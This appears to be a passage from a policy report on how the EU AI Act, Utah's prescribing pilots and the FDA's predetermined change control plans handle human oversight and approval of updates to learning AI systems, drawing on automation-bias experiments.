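The case is invented, and the paper does not measure how often such cases occur. The hospital's legal defence also looks weaker than the example suggests, because Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" training, and training on a version no longer in use may not be enough. But the hospital could only have retrained its staff if the provider had told it about the change.

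Ferrario and Hatherley do not propose announcing every update, since people who receive constant notices stop reading them. Their rule distinguishes two kinds of change by size. The provider first chooses a set of measures, such as accuracy, robustness and performance in subgroups, and divides the possible results into a few levels. A fall to a lower level calls for corrective action, withdrawal of the update or a new assessment. Smaller changes within a level are permitted, but the provider must disclose one when

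Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the list of measurements taken when the system entered service, m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold fixed for that system. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The doctor would see a short notice on the screen where she makes the decision, naming the patients whose recommendations may differ. Auditors would receive the full record, and the hospital would confirm that it had received the information.

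Whether the notice appears depends on which measures the provider tracks. Suppose the stroke provider tracks only accuracy, which rises from 0.90 to 0.91, and the false-alarm rate, which falls from 0.12 to 0.11. The distance is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so no notice appears. If the provider also tracks the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer, and this share rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the distance is 0.14 and the notice appears. A provider could therefore avoid ever disclosing a change by tracking only figures that look good.

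The fixed starting point also means that once the system has moved far from its first version, every later update triggers a notice, even one that changes almost nothing. A doctor who has read the third notice needs to know what has changed since then, so the software should also compare each version with the last one the provider disclosed.

The remedy narrows the objection considerably, because the same software that approves an update can calculate the distance and display the notice. A human release manager who approved the stroke update and told nobody would have left the doctor just as uninformed. Oversight becomes nominal when the doctor isn't told about an update, which can easily happen with automation because no one at the provider has read anything they could pass on. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future tests whether an on-screen notice changes how doctors behave.

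### How far the Act's own text answers the objection

Article 14 does not require a person to carry out every test. As defenders of automated re-assessment point out, it concerns systems in use, and the assessment procedure is in Article 43. But the assessment has to establish compliance with Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. A re-assessment must therefore cover whether a recruiter can still supervise the new version, which software can hardly check. For a system that learns continuously, the words "in use" even weaken the defenders' argument, because every change takes place during use.

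They also make a strong argument from the exception for pre-determined changes in Article 43(4). The legislators knew that learning systems would change without anyone assessing each change, so it would make little sense to read into Article 14 an unstated requirement that a person approve every adjustment an insulin pump makes. However, the exception removes only the duty to repeat the conformity assessment procedure, and the system must still meet Article 14 after each change.

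The exception for pre-determined changes may also cover less than a provider expects. Ferrario and Hatherley say that changes to screens, override functions, instructions and oversight roles can matter for conformity. If a provider's description of pre-determined changes deals only with accuracy, it may not cover an update that disrupts oversight. Hogan Lovells expects the exception to apply only to gradual changes that leave a device's function and intended use substantially the same.

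Article 13 closes part of the gap. The instructions for use must include the changes that the provider pre-determined, so a hospital knows from the start what may change, but it can't learn from them whether a change has happened.

The Act's logging rules give weaker support to automated assessment. They require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs, which shows that the legislators had no general distrust of automatic processes. But people still judge what the logs show, whereas release software makes the judgement itself. Logs are more useful as evidence afterwards. If each entry contains the model version, an expert can establish which version ranked an applicant and whether the recruiter had received any notice of that version by then.

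The speed of change, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also stresses, is a good reason to automate tests, but it also makes human oversight harder. If an assessor's report is out of date within weeks, so is what the recruiter learned about the system in January. The oversight requirement still applies even if it is hard to meet in practice.

### Software as an aid to the people who check

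Micklitz and Sartor make the broadest legal case for using AI to apply the AI Act. They observe that the Act regulates AI but overlooks its use as a tool for compliance and enforcement. They argue that market surveillance, data protection and fundamental rights authorities, notified bodies and several EU institutions must all generate, exchange and read information, and that many national authorities have too few staff or too little expertise. They admit that there is little empirical evidence on this, but think that shared tools could raise standards and reduce the differences between countries.

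They describe tools for several tasks:

- Statistical methods can test accuracy and detect unfair outcomes.
- Language models can draft technical documentation, summarise it and extract the passages that an inspector needs.
- Explanation tools can help deployers and authorities understand individual outputs.
- Formal models of legal rules can detect some breaches automatically, for example when a system misses a numerical benchmark for accuracy or when a required document is missing.

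The last of these is closest to automated re-assessment. Micklitz and Sartor argue that meeting the human-oversight requirement in Article 14 may itself require automated analysis, because some systems are so fast and complex that people can supervise them only with technical help.

These proposals have three important limits. Statistical definitions of fairness can give incompatible results, and none captures fairness itself, which is politically contested, so the figures are only proxies. Computers can support the calculation of a remaining risk, but deciding whether that risk is acceptable takes more than a checklist, because its probability and severity must be weighed against the system's benefits. Language models also have limited reliability, so careful human control of their results is indispensable. Models have become much more capable since 2024, which weakens this third limit,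 but the first two do not depend on how good the tool is.

Claudette, a system that Sartor helped develop, shows a further limit. It was trained on examples classified by legal experts, and it successfully sorts clauses in consumer contracts into fair, potentially unfair and unfair. But it examines only the wording and cannot determine whether a company does what the clause promises. An authority that supervises AI systems has to find out whether the provider's documents are true. Unlike consumer contracts, which anyone can check, technical documentation is not public, and it may leave out practices of doubtful legality. Software that compares a provider's files with the law would miss those practices.

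Micklitz and Sartor consistently present these tools as support for human experts. Their argument therefore justifies letting a provider automate the measurements and a notified body use software to search the files for contradictions. It gives little support to a "living certificate" that computers renew without anyone reading the report.

### What a provider may automate

As currently worded, Article 14 contains no right to approve updates. A provider may therefore let software test a pre-determined change and release it without a person's approval, if overseers can still do what the article requires of them with the new version. This condition continues to apply after the first assessment, because Article 14 requires that systems can be overseen "during the period in which they are in use". The initial assessment should therefore cover how the provider will tell deployers about updates,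 as well as how far accuracy may fall.

A substantial modification, however, requires a new conformity assessment, which includes judgements that software cannot make. Requirements other than Article 14 call for such judgements, so the obstacle would remain even without it.

Data protection law has little bearing on this question. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. It may apply to the rejection of a job applicant, but deciding whether a version of a model passes assessment is not a decision about a person.

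A court could still read the Act more strictly. The Court of Justice often interprets EU law by its purpose, and it might hold that overseeing a system that rewrites itself includes overseeing the rewriting. It has not been able to rule on this yet because the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. Open questions include whether "effectively" requires overseers to actually resist automation bias, whether an unannounced update within the agreed limits can breach Article 14, and whether a deployer may refuse an update and keep the old version.

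Official guidance does not yet address these points. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and that human oversight is a condition of compliance. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk requirements by having an employee sign off each output. In Spain, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* covers Article 14, but it cannot bind a court.

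A European standard may eventually be more specific. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute (ISS) listed *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), its adoption of a European draft on transparency and human oversight, as a newly approved project. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. The European standard would also be a natural place for a rule on when a provider must tell overseers that the system has changed.

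## Does human review of automated results work in practice?

If software is allowed to approve updates on its own, the people who supervise the system have to catch whatever it missed. Requiring a person to approve each update similarly assumes that whoever reads the test report will notice what is wrong with it. Experiments on how well people check automated results give reason to doubt both assumptions, although they mostly concern single decisions rather than new versions of a model.

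### How often reviewers catch a wrong result

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw each image with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

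| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The simulated AI erred in 30% of cases, and a real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a wrong suggestion, but does not measure how often wrong answers reach patients.

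Pathologists resisted wrong AI advice more than the radiologists did, but the reported rate understates how often they followed it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and turning a right answer into a wrong one in 38. The paper divides 38 by 560 and reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when its advice was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger. The experts may have resisted the advice more than the radiologists did partly because they had committed themselves to an estimate before seeing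 it.

People can also do better on average with an AI and still be poor at catching its mistakes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that readers of X-ray images gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, while students lost 9.6 when it was wrong. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy would miss these losses, which occur in the cases human oversight is meant to catch.

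The experiment closest to the CV-ranking system comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and rejected the rest, whether or not the AI discriminated. According to the Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. In this experiment, replacing the model helped applicants more than having a professional check it. If an update made the CV-ranking system unfair to women, most recruiters would probably keep following it about as often as before.

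Some researchers think such experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. This criticism is fair for the online studies, but the mammography and hiring experiments tested professionals on tasks close to their jobs.

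The effort needed to correct an error also seems to affect human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers would therefore probably approve too many releases if approval took one click and rejection required a written justification.

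### From single decisions to new versions

None of these experiments studied how people approve model updates. The participants judged one image or one applicant at a time. A release manager reads a table of aggregate results for a version that will make thousands of decisions. She has hours or days, can order another test, and sees perhaps 52 versions a year. These conditions should make her more careful than a radiologist working through 50 images.

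Her year resembles the mammography experiment in one respect, however, because she sees a long run of correct verdicts before the first wrong one. After 30 weeks in which "pass" was the right answer, she has little reason to doubt a pass in the 31st. The experiments therefore give grounds to expect automation bias among people who approve updates, but the error rates in the experiments, whether 7% or 80%, do not apply to this work.

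They apply more directly to the deployer's staff, who go on reviewing single decisions after an update. Staff also have a harder task because many faults in a new version don't show in any single decision. The retrained CV-ranking model shortlisted 19% of women and 25% of men. A recruiter with 20 female applicants would on average see about one woman fewer on the shortlist than if the rates were equal. To tell the two rates apart reliably, with the same error settings as in the disease-detection test, she would need about 750 women and 750 men. Software can count that many in a second. But a recruiter may notice that the model has put a qualified welder last because his CV uses an old name for the trade, a fault that no metric in the control file covers.

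Reviewers' behavior also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Stevenson that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. This is the opposite of automation bias, and a one-hour experiment would have been too short to detect it.

People who look only at alarms are also prone to alarm fatigue, which means they stop responding because most of the alarms are false. Suppose the provider's software tracks 20 measures every week, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. That makes about 21 false alarms a year. If the system really goes wrong twice a year, more than nine alarms in ten are false, and a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would usually be right. The provider could make the alarms less sensitive, but then the software would miss more real losses, especially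 in small groups.

### How to test whether oversight works

Since results vary so much between tasks, a provider would have to test its own reviewers rather than assume they are effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments and finds serious problems at both extremes.

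A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told that people tend to trust AI too much, whether she has had suitable training, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and familiar from other product rules, but a recruiter who accepts every ranking could satisfy all three items. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a more demanding list for hiring systems. Its questions include whether overseers can adjust rankings outside a few predefined exceptions, and whether their disagreements with the AI feed into system updates. An auditor can use such questions to find missing features, but a recruiter may have every feature and still overlook a bad ranking.

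Making the list longer does not solve this, and an auditor could always ask for more detail about, for example, the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare different explanations or working conditions. Such experiments measure what the law is meant to ensure, but they are expensive and require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one hospital may not hold at another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, and whether an update or a change of staff should prompt a repeat. For a system that changes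 every week, this is the most serious problem, because both the overseers and the model would need weekly tests.

If a provider plants 20 wrong rankings in a recruiter's ordinary work and she catches 14, her measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 88%. To show that an update had lowered the rate from 70% to 60%, the provider would need about 350 planted errors before the update and 350 after it, so it would have to pool results from many recruiters.

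The experiment must also count the times she overrides a good ranking, because a recruiter who rejects everything catches every planted error. Under the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar, oversight should reduce both the AI's risks and those that people introduce by intervening. Planting errors also has limits, because a recruiter who knows about the test will look harder than usual. Somebody also has to decide which rankings are wrong, which is hardest where fairness is at stake.

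Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. For a learning system, the size of the change would be a better guide to when an experiment is needed. The provider could run one for the initial assessment and repeat it only when an update changes the system's behaviour enough that overseers have to be told, as judged by a measure such as the one Ferrario and Hatherley propose. Smaller updates would need only the checklist, much of which software can go through by itself.

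### Four ways to divide the work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles for a person: "in the loop", approving each decision; "on the loop", stepping in on exceptions; and "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing totals. For model updates, a fourth arrangement is useful, in which people check a sample of decisions after release. The table applies all four to the CV-ranking system with weekly versions, assuming that reading one test report carefully takes four hours.

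| Design | Yearly workload | Typical failure | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every version | 52 reports, about 210 hours | Approval becomes a habit | Time, a report she can understand, and freedom to refuse |
| A person approves only flagged versions | 12 to 35 reports, about 50 to 140 hours | Nobody looks at a bad version that passed | Tests that rarely flag good versions, and the skill to diagnose a failure |
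| A person samples decisions after release | 1,200 decisions, at 100 a month | Harm comes before the check, and rare faults escape it | Logs that show the model version, and a quick way back to the old one |
| A person sets the limits and can halt updates | Several days at the start, then periodic reviews | The limits are too loose or out of date, and nobody uses the stop | Deep knowledge of how customers use the system, and authority over releases |

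Approving every version of the CV-ranking system is feasible because it takes roughly an eighth of a full-time job. It is not feasible for 10,000 insulin pumps that each learn separately, which would produce 520,000 reports a year. The greater danger with the CV-ranking system is that the release manager agrees with whatever verdict is at the top of the report. The provider could hide the verdict until she has recorded her own, which is the order the pathologists followed. It could also slip in an occasional report on a version known to be bad.

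The reviewer also needs protection from her own employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for real oversight, including that overseers know they may override the system, that their training includes cases in which it was wrong, and that overriding it does not hurt their careers. A release manager whose bonus depends on how many releases are on time does not meet the last condition, regardless of her job description.

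Reviewing only flagged versions saves less work than one might expect. With five independent tests at 80% power, software will flag about two in three good versions, or about 35 a year. Raising the power to 95%, which takes more test cases, cuts the number to about 12. Passing a bad version, which also happened in the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, is a worse error because nobody sees it. Reviewers would catch some of these errors by also reading a few randomly chosen reports on passed versions.

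In the last design, people make fewer but larger judgements. Automation bias is probably less of a threat when someone is deciding how much accuracy the system may lose, because they see no recommended answer unless the testing tool suggests a default. This design also best fits the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes. But a mistake in the limits affects every later version, and the power to halt updates is of little use if the person who holds it learns of a problem only at the yearly review. A provider would do well to combine this design with review of flagged versions and a modest sample of real decisions, because the sample is the only check that does not depend on someone having chosen the right metric.

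### A staged schedule in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how human review can shrink as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels there without a doctor writing the prescription. It scores the patient's acne from facial photographs and picks one of eight medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) lists the number of patients for each stage of the pilot.

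| Patients | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions directly, and physicians review all of them afterwards, every week |
| All later patients | Physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company needs more than a certain number of patients to advance. The AI's prescriptions must agree with the physicians' judgement in at least 95% of cases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary. The AI must also never have missed a "hard stop", a case such as pregnancy that it has to hand over to a physician. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe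 adverse event brings back full review.

The 95% benchmark is weaker than it looks. If the decision rested on 100 cases, an AI with a long-run agreement rate of only 92% would still reach the benchmark 18% of the time. The state office speaks of "hundreds of cases", which would make this less likely. But the physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be automation bias, which more cases would not remove. The agreement rate would be more trustworthy if the physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

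Utah has varied the schedule for other companies. Legion Health's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which they check beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. The office also tightened its agreement with Doctronic, which renews many common medicines. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so results on a few popular drugs might have allowed it to advance for all the others. Now it needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

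The last stage catches only fairly common faults. If the acne app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100, a fault that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample. If physicians recognise only half the affected cases they check, the chance of catching the fault that month falls to 39%. A fault that affects one patient in 500 has only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, so patients' complaints may well reveal it first. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but the mammography experiment suggests that continuous review can also miss a great deal. For acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, a monthly sample may be enough.

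The Utah schedule has a gap if it is used as a template for systems that keep learning. It bases the amount of review on the number of patients, and the state office's list of events that bring back full review does not include a new version of the model. If Nolla retrained its model after the 500th patient, that list alone would leave the new version subject to review of only a 10% sample, although no physician had checked its prescriptions in advance.

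Restarting the schedule after every update would close the gap but add a lot of work for physicians. With weekly updates and 1,000 patients a month, about 43% of patients would always be in the first stage, and physicians would have to make 10,400 checks a year, compared with 800 with quarterly updates. Sending physicians only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree would take less work. If the versions disagreed on 4% of cases, physicians would check about 480 cases a year, even with weekly updates. They would see what each update had changed, but not the mistakes that both versions make.

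## How do medical-device regulators approve changes in advance?

US medical-device law deals directly with new versions of a model, unlike Utah's schedule. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the FDA can approve those changes together with the device. The PCCP is the most developed counterpart to the AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes.

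### From a proposal to a statute

According to the US Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission, which is another 510(k) for most AI devices and a supplement to the original approval for high-risk devices. In 2019 the FDA proposed that manufacturers of software that learns could instead state beforehand what they intended to change (the "pre-specifications") and how they would do so safely (the "algorithm change protocol").

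Congress gave advance approval of device changes a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

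Section 515C also protects against bio-creep from one product to the next. A company can get 510(k) clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the company must compare its device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

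The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it explains when a change still requires a new submission. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

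### The three parts of a plan

Fibresolve, the device for diagnosing lung scarring, shows how a plan works. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis before they resort to a biopsy. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe its update to version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Most of them work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

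The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA's December 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also say how often updates are expected and whether all devices will receive the same one. A product like the insulin pump, which adapts to one wearer, would need a "local" adaptation, and its plan should state which conditions justify it. IMVARIA made one planned change to Fibresolve, adding a second image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

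The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the FDA recommends | Fibresolve version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the manufacturer will collect and label data, and keep test cases separate from training cases | Training on the patients used to develop version 1, testing on 300 others |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | A new image model works alongside the old one |
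| Performance evaluation | Measures, statistical tests and pass marks, with comparisons against both the original and the latest version | Sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and a loss of at most 10 points against version 1 |
| Update procedures | How updates reach devices, how users learn about them, and how monitoring continues | The old model works alone when the new inputs are missing |

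Retraining can be harder than it appears in the protocol. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that privacy law may prevent a manufacturer from keeping all its old patient data. If the manufacturer then retrains the model only on new cases, the model may lose much of what it had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to keep a sample of old cases and mix them with the new ones.

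The protocol should state that if a change fails its evaluation, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. However, the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a file was corrupted. But each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so a careful plan would define in advance which failures justify another test.

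In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with each change against the unmodified device, explains how the tests control the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues use the terms of the 2019 proposal and describe only the first two parts of the plan. An impact assessment for version 2 would have to consider patients without a lung capacity measurement. The 300 test patients included 29 of these, and only eight of the 29 had the disease, which is too few to show whether the old model works as well for such patients as the new combination does for the rest.

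### What happens after authorisation

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without seeking authorisation again. The manufacturer runs the tests, judges the results and records them in its own quality system. This process resembles internal control under the AI Act, except that an outside body, the FDA, has already examined the pass marks.

A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and the changed device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law. The FDA can then seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't simply relax a margin that its latest version has failed to meet.

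The update to Fibresolve was not a difficult test of its plan. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 without it, compared with 29. These figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of the ten patients on whom the versions disagreed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call it modest and not statistically significant.

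The 10-point margin was generous. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41%, so losing 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it detected. Version 2 would also have met a 2-point margin, since the 95% confidence interval for its change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. A later, worse version could still pass under the 10-point margin.

IMVARIA also reused the 300 patients from the study behind the original authorisation, though doing so once probably matters little. The plan called for checks that performance had not dropped too much in any subgroup, but the paper describes its subgroup comparisons as exploratory. In patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

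IMVARIA trained version 2 of Fibresolve on the original development data, not on data from patients examined with the device after it went on sale. The update is therefore a planned redesign and provides little evidence about systems that learn in use.

### What a plan may not cover

A change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use and be intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. In general, it must not change the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised the device. The FDA believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective for new indications.

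The FDA's examples of suitable changes within these limits include retraining the model on new data of the same type, making it work with other scanners, adding a limited number of inputs, and adapting it to a subgroup of the original patients. IMVARIA could therefore add lung capacity to Fibresolve's inputs, but it could not use the plan to make the device detect lung cancer.

The FDA also considers the risk of each device, so it may accept a change for one product and refuse it for another. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still have the device authorised.

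### Whether software may release updates by itself

The FDA guidance expressly includes changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning", and does not require a person to verify each update. But in the December 2024 text, the FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for such changes, and notes that they involve additional complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* accordingly warns manufacturers not to treat a plan as blanket permission for autonomous learning.

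Quality rules may still require a person to be involved. When the FDA wrote the guidance, these rules required manufacturers to review and approve design changes and to document the approvals. Since February 2026 they have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar overall to the earlier requirements. A manufacturer might argue that by approving the protocol it approved every update within the boundaries. The main text of the guidance does not settle whether that would satisfy the rules.

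Labelling is another difficulty. The FDA wants the label to describe the version the user has, including changes specific to one site. That is easy for Fibresolve, but much harder for thousands of insulin pumps that each learn separately.

The FDA was still asking such questions in late 2025. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides on generative AI for mental health, lists questions about how specific a plan can be for this technology, which boundaries automatic updates need, and how to keep the label up to date when they occur. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, so these questions had apparently not yet been tested on a marketed product.

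### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan. The earliest plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

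*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of these were in radiology. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The studies probably defined AI devices or plans differently. In both, the great majority of devices had no plan. There appears to be no published breakdown of the kinds of change the authorised plans cover.

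It is not clear why so few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained them, and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified. Many manufacturers may not intend to update their models. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported updates with new data. But that finding mostly reflects the period before plans were available, and slow, expensive re-approval may have discouraged updates. If it did, more manufacturers should start using plans as they become familiar with them.

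Users of these devices can't always see what a plan contains. Among the authorised plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The study concerns public reporting, so the FDA may have seen items that are missing from these reports.

Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, 33% notices in the software and 30% direct correspondence; some used several methods. In Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, the doctor needed to learn about the update while making a decision. Revised instructions would probably not have helped her, and only a third of these devices would have shown her a notice in the software.

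No published study appears to have compared devices updated under plans with devices that went through a new FDA review, so it is unknown whether harmful updates get through more often under plans. The FDA asked for public comments in September 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and Congress has told it to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance.

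### The conflict in European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exception like the one in Article 43(4) of the AI Act. Von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn explained in *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, while the AI Act was still a draft, that device law certifies AI in a fixed state. Under section 4.10 of the Regulation's Annex IX, the notified body must decide on every change to an approved device that may affect its safety or performance, even if it only issues an addendum to the certificate.

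Most AI medical devices fall under both laws. Suppose IMVARIA sold Fibresolve in the EU and had described version 2 in the initial assessment. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, that Act would not require a new assessment for version 2. But the update was meant to improve diagnosis, so it could affect performance. On a literal reading of section 4.10, IMVARIA would therefore have to report it and wait for a decision.

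*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". It adds that the AI Act does not specify how detailed a description of pre-determined changes must be, so two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same plan.

### Joint guidance that does not bind

The recommendation to leave pre-determined changes out of reassessment comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of experts from the member states, and the AI Board, which brings together member-state representatives under the AI Act. Their joint document, *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025), is also numbered AIB 2025-1 and is dated June 2025. According to RAPS, they reason that such changes should not count as changes to the certified device if the initial assessment covered them. Section 4.10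 would then not apply to them.

The reasoning resembles that of the FDA, which treats an authorised plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so an update under the plan is part of what it has already authorised. However, Congress wrote the American exemption into a statute, while the European one depends on a generous reading of a provision that refers to any change that may affect safety or performance.

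MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* includes a disclaimer that its views are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law. The document also does not represent the Commission's official position. The groups describe it as a first set of answers that they will keep updating.

A notified body therefore takes a risk if it follows the recommendation. If a planned update harmed a patient and a court later decided that section 4.10 did apply, the notified body would have skipped a legally required check, and the guidance might not protect it. If it reviews the update anyway, the manufacturer bears most of the burden, through fees and delay, so notified bodies have good reason to stay strict. A manufacturer would do well to ask its notified body before the initial assessment how it will treat the planned changes, and to get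 the answer in writing. Amending Annex IX would remove the conflict.

### International work and the missing EU guidance

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which the FDA, the EU and other regulators coordinate their rules, has also issued guidance on predetermined change control plans. According to Hogan Lovells, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, how new data will lead to them, how it will keep evaluating performance, and how it will manage risks throughout the product's life. These elements largely match the FDA's three parts. U.S., Canadian and U.K. regulators had already published joint principles in 2023 that require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable.

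The MDCG and the AI Board have indicated that EU guidance on such plans will follow and will probably build on the forum's work. None appears to have come out by early December 2026. The law firm King & Spalding notes that once the Commission publishes its general guidelines on substantial modification, their application to medical devices will need to be assessed.

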